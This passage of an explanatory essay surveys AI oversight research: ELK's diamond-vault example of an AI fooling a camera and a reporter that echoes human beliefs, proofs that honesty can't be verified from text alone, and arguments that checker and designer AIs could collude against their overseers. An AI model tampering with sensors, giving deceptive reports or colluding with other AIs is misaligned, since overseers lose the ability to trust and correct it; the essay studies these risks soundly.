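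Software that blocks every action outside the plan would prevent some departures, but it would not prevent harm that the plan allows. If the plan lets an agent raise the embankment "as needed", the agent can flood the village without departing from the plan.

Forcing an agent to follow its plan exactly would cause other problems. If the plan assumes clay and the survey finds gravel, the agent should stop and propose a change rather than carry on, and somebody then has to check it.

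### The diamond in the vault

Even if the council thinks to ask whether any house in the valley will flood, it still needs a true answer from the planner, and it may have no independent way to check the answer.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond to illustrate the problem. The AI controls a vault full of machinery that the owners don't know how to operate. Part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI learns which predicted videos people would approve of, then searches for actions that lead to such videos.

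Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others might let a thief take it while tampering with the camera so the picture still looks right. To predict that picture correctly, the AI must in some sense contain the information that the camera no longer shows the room. Information that is inside the model but not revealed by its output is called latent knowledge.

The obvious way to get at it is to train an extra part of the model, called a reporter, to answer questions. The trainers use cases where people are sure of the answer, including clumsy tampering that anyone could spot. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly in cases that people can't judge.

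But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" translates the model's conclusions into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens | Camera shows a diamond? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
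| The vault keeps the thief out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | No |
| The thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | Yes | No | Yes |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, where the reporters agree. If the trainers sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies their mistakes. Adding cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues think relying on ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI would be unnecessarily dangerous.

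In the town, river gauges could serve the same purpose as the camera. A planner that searched for good gauge readings might send the water around the gauges and into the village. A human simulator would then report that no house will flood, because the council would conclude that from the readings.

To answer honestly, the AI must also translate what it knows into terms a person uses. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the three researchers wrote the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a person's. The vault's AI might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". That translation is simple enough, but a more capable AI may use concepts that don't match ours as neatly.

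ARC later held a contest for solutions. One strategy given an honourable mention in the *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations in which the camera shows the same picture, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might earn the reward by reacting to an irrelevant hidden detail, such as which door the thief used.

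*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based on feedback about an AI's behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. Its developers can check its answers about wind, but they have no sunshine measurements to compare its answers with. An AI that gives its own best guess about sunshine can therefore earn the same reward as one that says whatever the developers would conclude.

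Training might still produce honest AI, and the theorem doesn't show that this is unlikely. The theorem also doesn't cover methods based on examining the model's internals.

Friedl and colleagues also explain why sharing the AI's data may not be enough. A person can receive a drone's laser scans live but be unable to interpret them, while the drone's AI uses the same scans to judge the shape and distance of nearby objects. A council with all the planner's river data could similarly be unable to interpret it.

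*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports a related proof that, under the paper's assumptions, a supervisor with limited resources who sees only a model's text can't verify whether the model is being honest about what it knows. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's "further questions", because each answer only gives the council more text.

Some researchers are more hopeful about getting models to reveal what they know. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can use a model's internal activity to recover information about what is true. It proposes training a model under oversight that ranges from poor to good, then having it answer as if its evaluator were ideal.

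*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that methods without human supervision can match or beat human supervision on various tasks. But it cites Farquhar and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that such methods often miss a model's knowledge because other patterns in the model are just as prominent.

Researchers can only score these methods on questions whose answers they know, but the council needs help with questions that nobody around it can answer. In a fairer test, non-experts would train the model on a subject they don't understand, and experts would only mark the results.

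### Steering without following every step

In his essay series *AI Prospects*, the technology writer Eric Drexler says he thinks people don't have to trust AI systems smarter than themselves. He expects AI to become so specialised that even being a generalist is a specialised role. People could then look for safety in how they arrange many systems, without depending on the good intentions of any one. The town, for example, might commission plans from several competing AI services, have other services check them, and let the council choose.

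Competition would help when the council doesn't know what to ask. If four services propose defences costing between £30 million and £36 million, and a fifth proposes one for £22 million, the council should ask what the fifth has left out. If one service's map includes the village and the others stop at the town boundary, the council learns about a risk it might never have considered. This can work even if some of the services are dishonest, but not if they all leave out the same thing.

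Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI list that playing AI systems off against each other will stop working once they can reason reliably about each other's code. In his example, an AI that wants to make paperclips checks a design by an AI that wants to make staples. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment, the two will in effect work together against the people who set them up.

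Keeping the services apart wouldn't prevent this, because the designer doesn't need to know the checker's goals. But the argument applies only to AI systems that can verify such commitments, which Yudkowsky says no human-level intelligence can do. It isn't a reason to avoid competing services before AI systems gain that ability.

In *What Success Might Look Like*, Juggins imagines people steering AI systems whose work they can't follow. Alice runs a company where an AI called SuperMind does research far beyond her understanding. Her assistant, a copy of SuperMind called Bob, spends the night turning the research into models and demonstrations. In the morning she questions Bob for a few hours, Bob adjusts the models in response, and they settle on some key decisions for her to make.

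Alice focuses on how the research will affect people, much as someone can tell that a kettle is broken without knowing how to make one. Juggins contrasts this with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink. The clients should have told him what they wanted to achieve. Likewise, the council should tell its planner the most flood risk allowed for any house in the valley and let the planner decide the height of the embankment.

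Another character, Charlie, has the job of questioning AI systems and giving them feedback. Juggins accepts that Charlie could never catch a system that was trying to deceive him, and relies on other AI systems to catch it. Some of the systems that check Bob's work come from a different company. Charlie's feedback is meant to keep the systems' values in line with what people want as the world changes.

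People in this story have a lot of influence over what the AI systems do, but the systems stay within bounds mainly because of their training and because they check each other. Juggins assumes that the technical problem of training AI systems to follow human instructions and want human feedback is already solved. Even then, the arrangement would eventually fail if people like Alice stopped taking their jobs seriously. If the training had failed, Alice could ask good questions and still get a convincing presentation of a plan that Bob wasn't carrying out.
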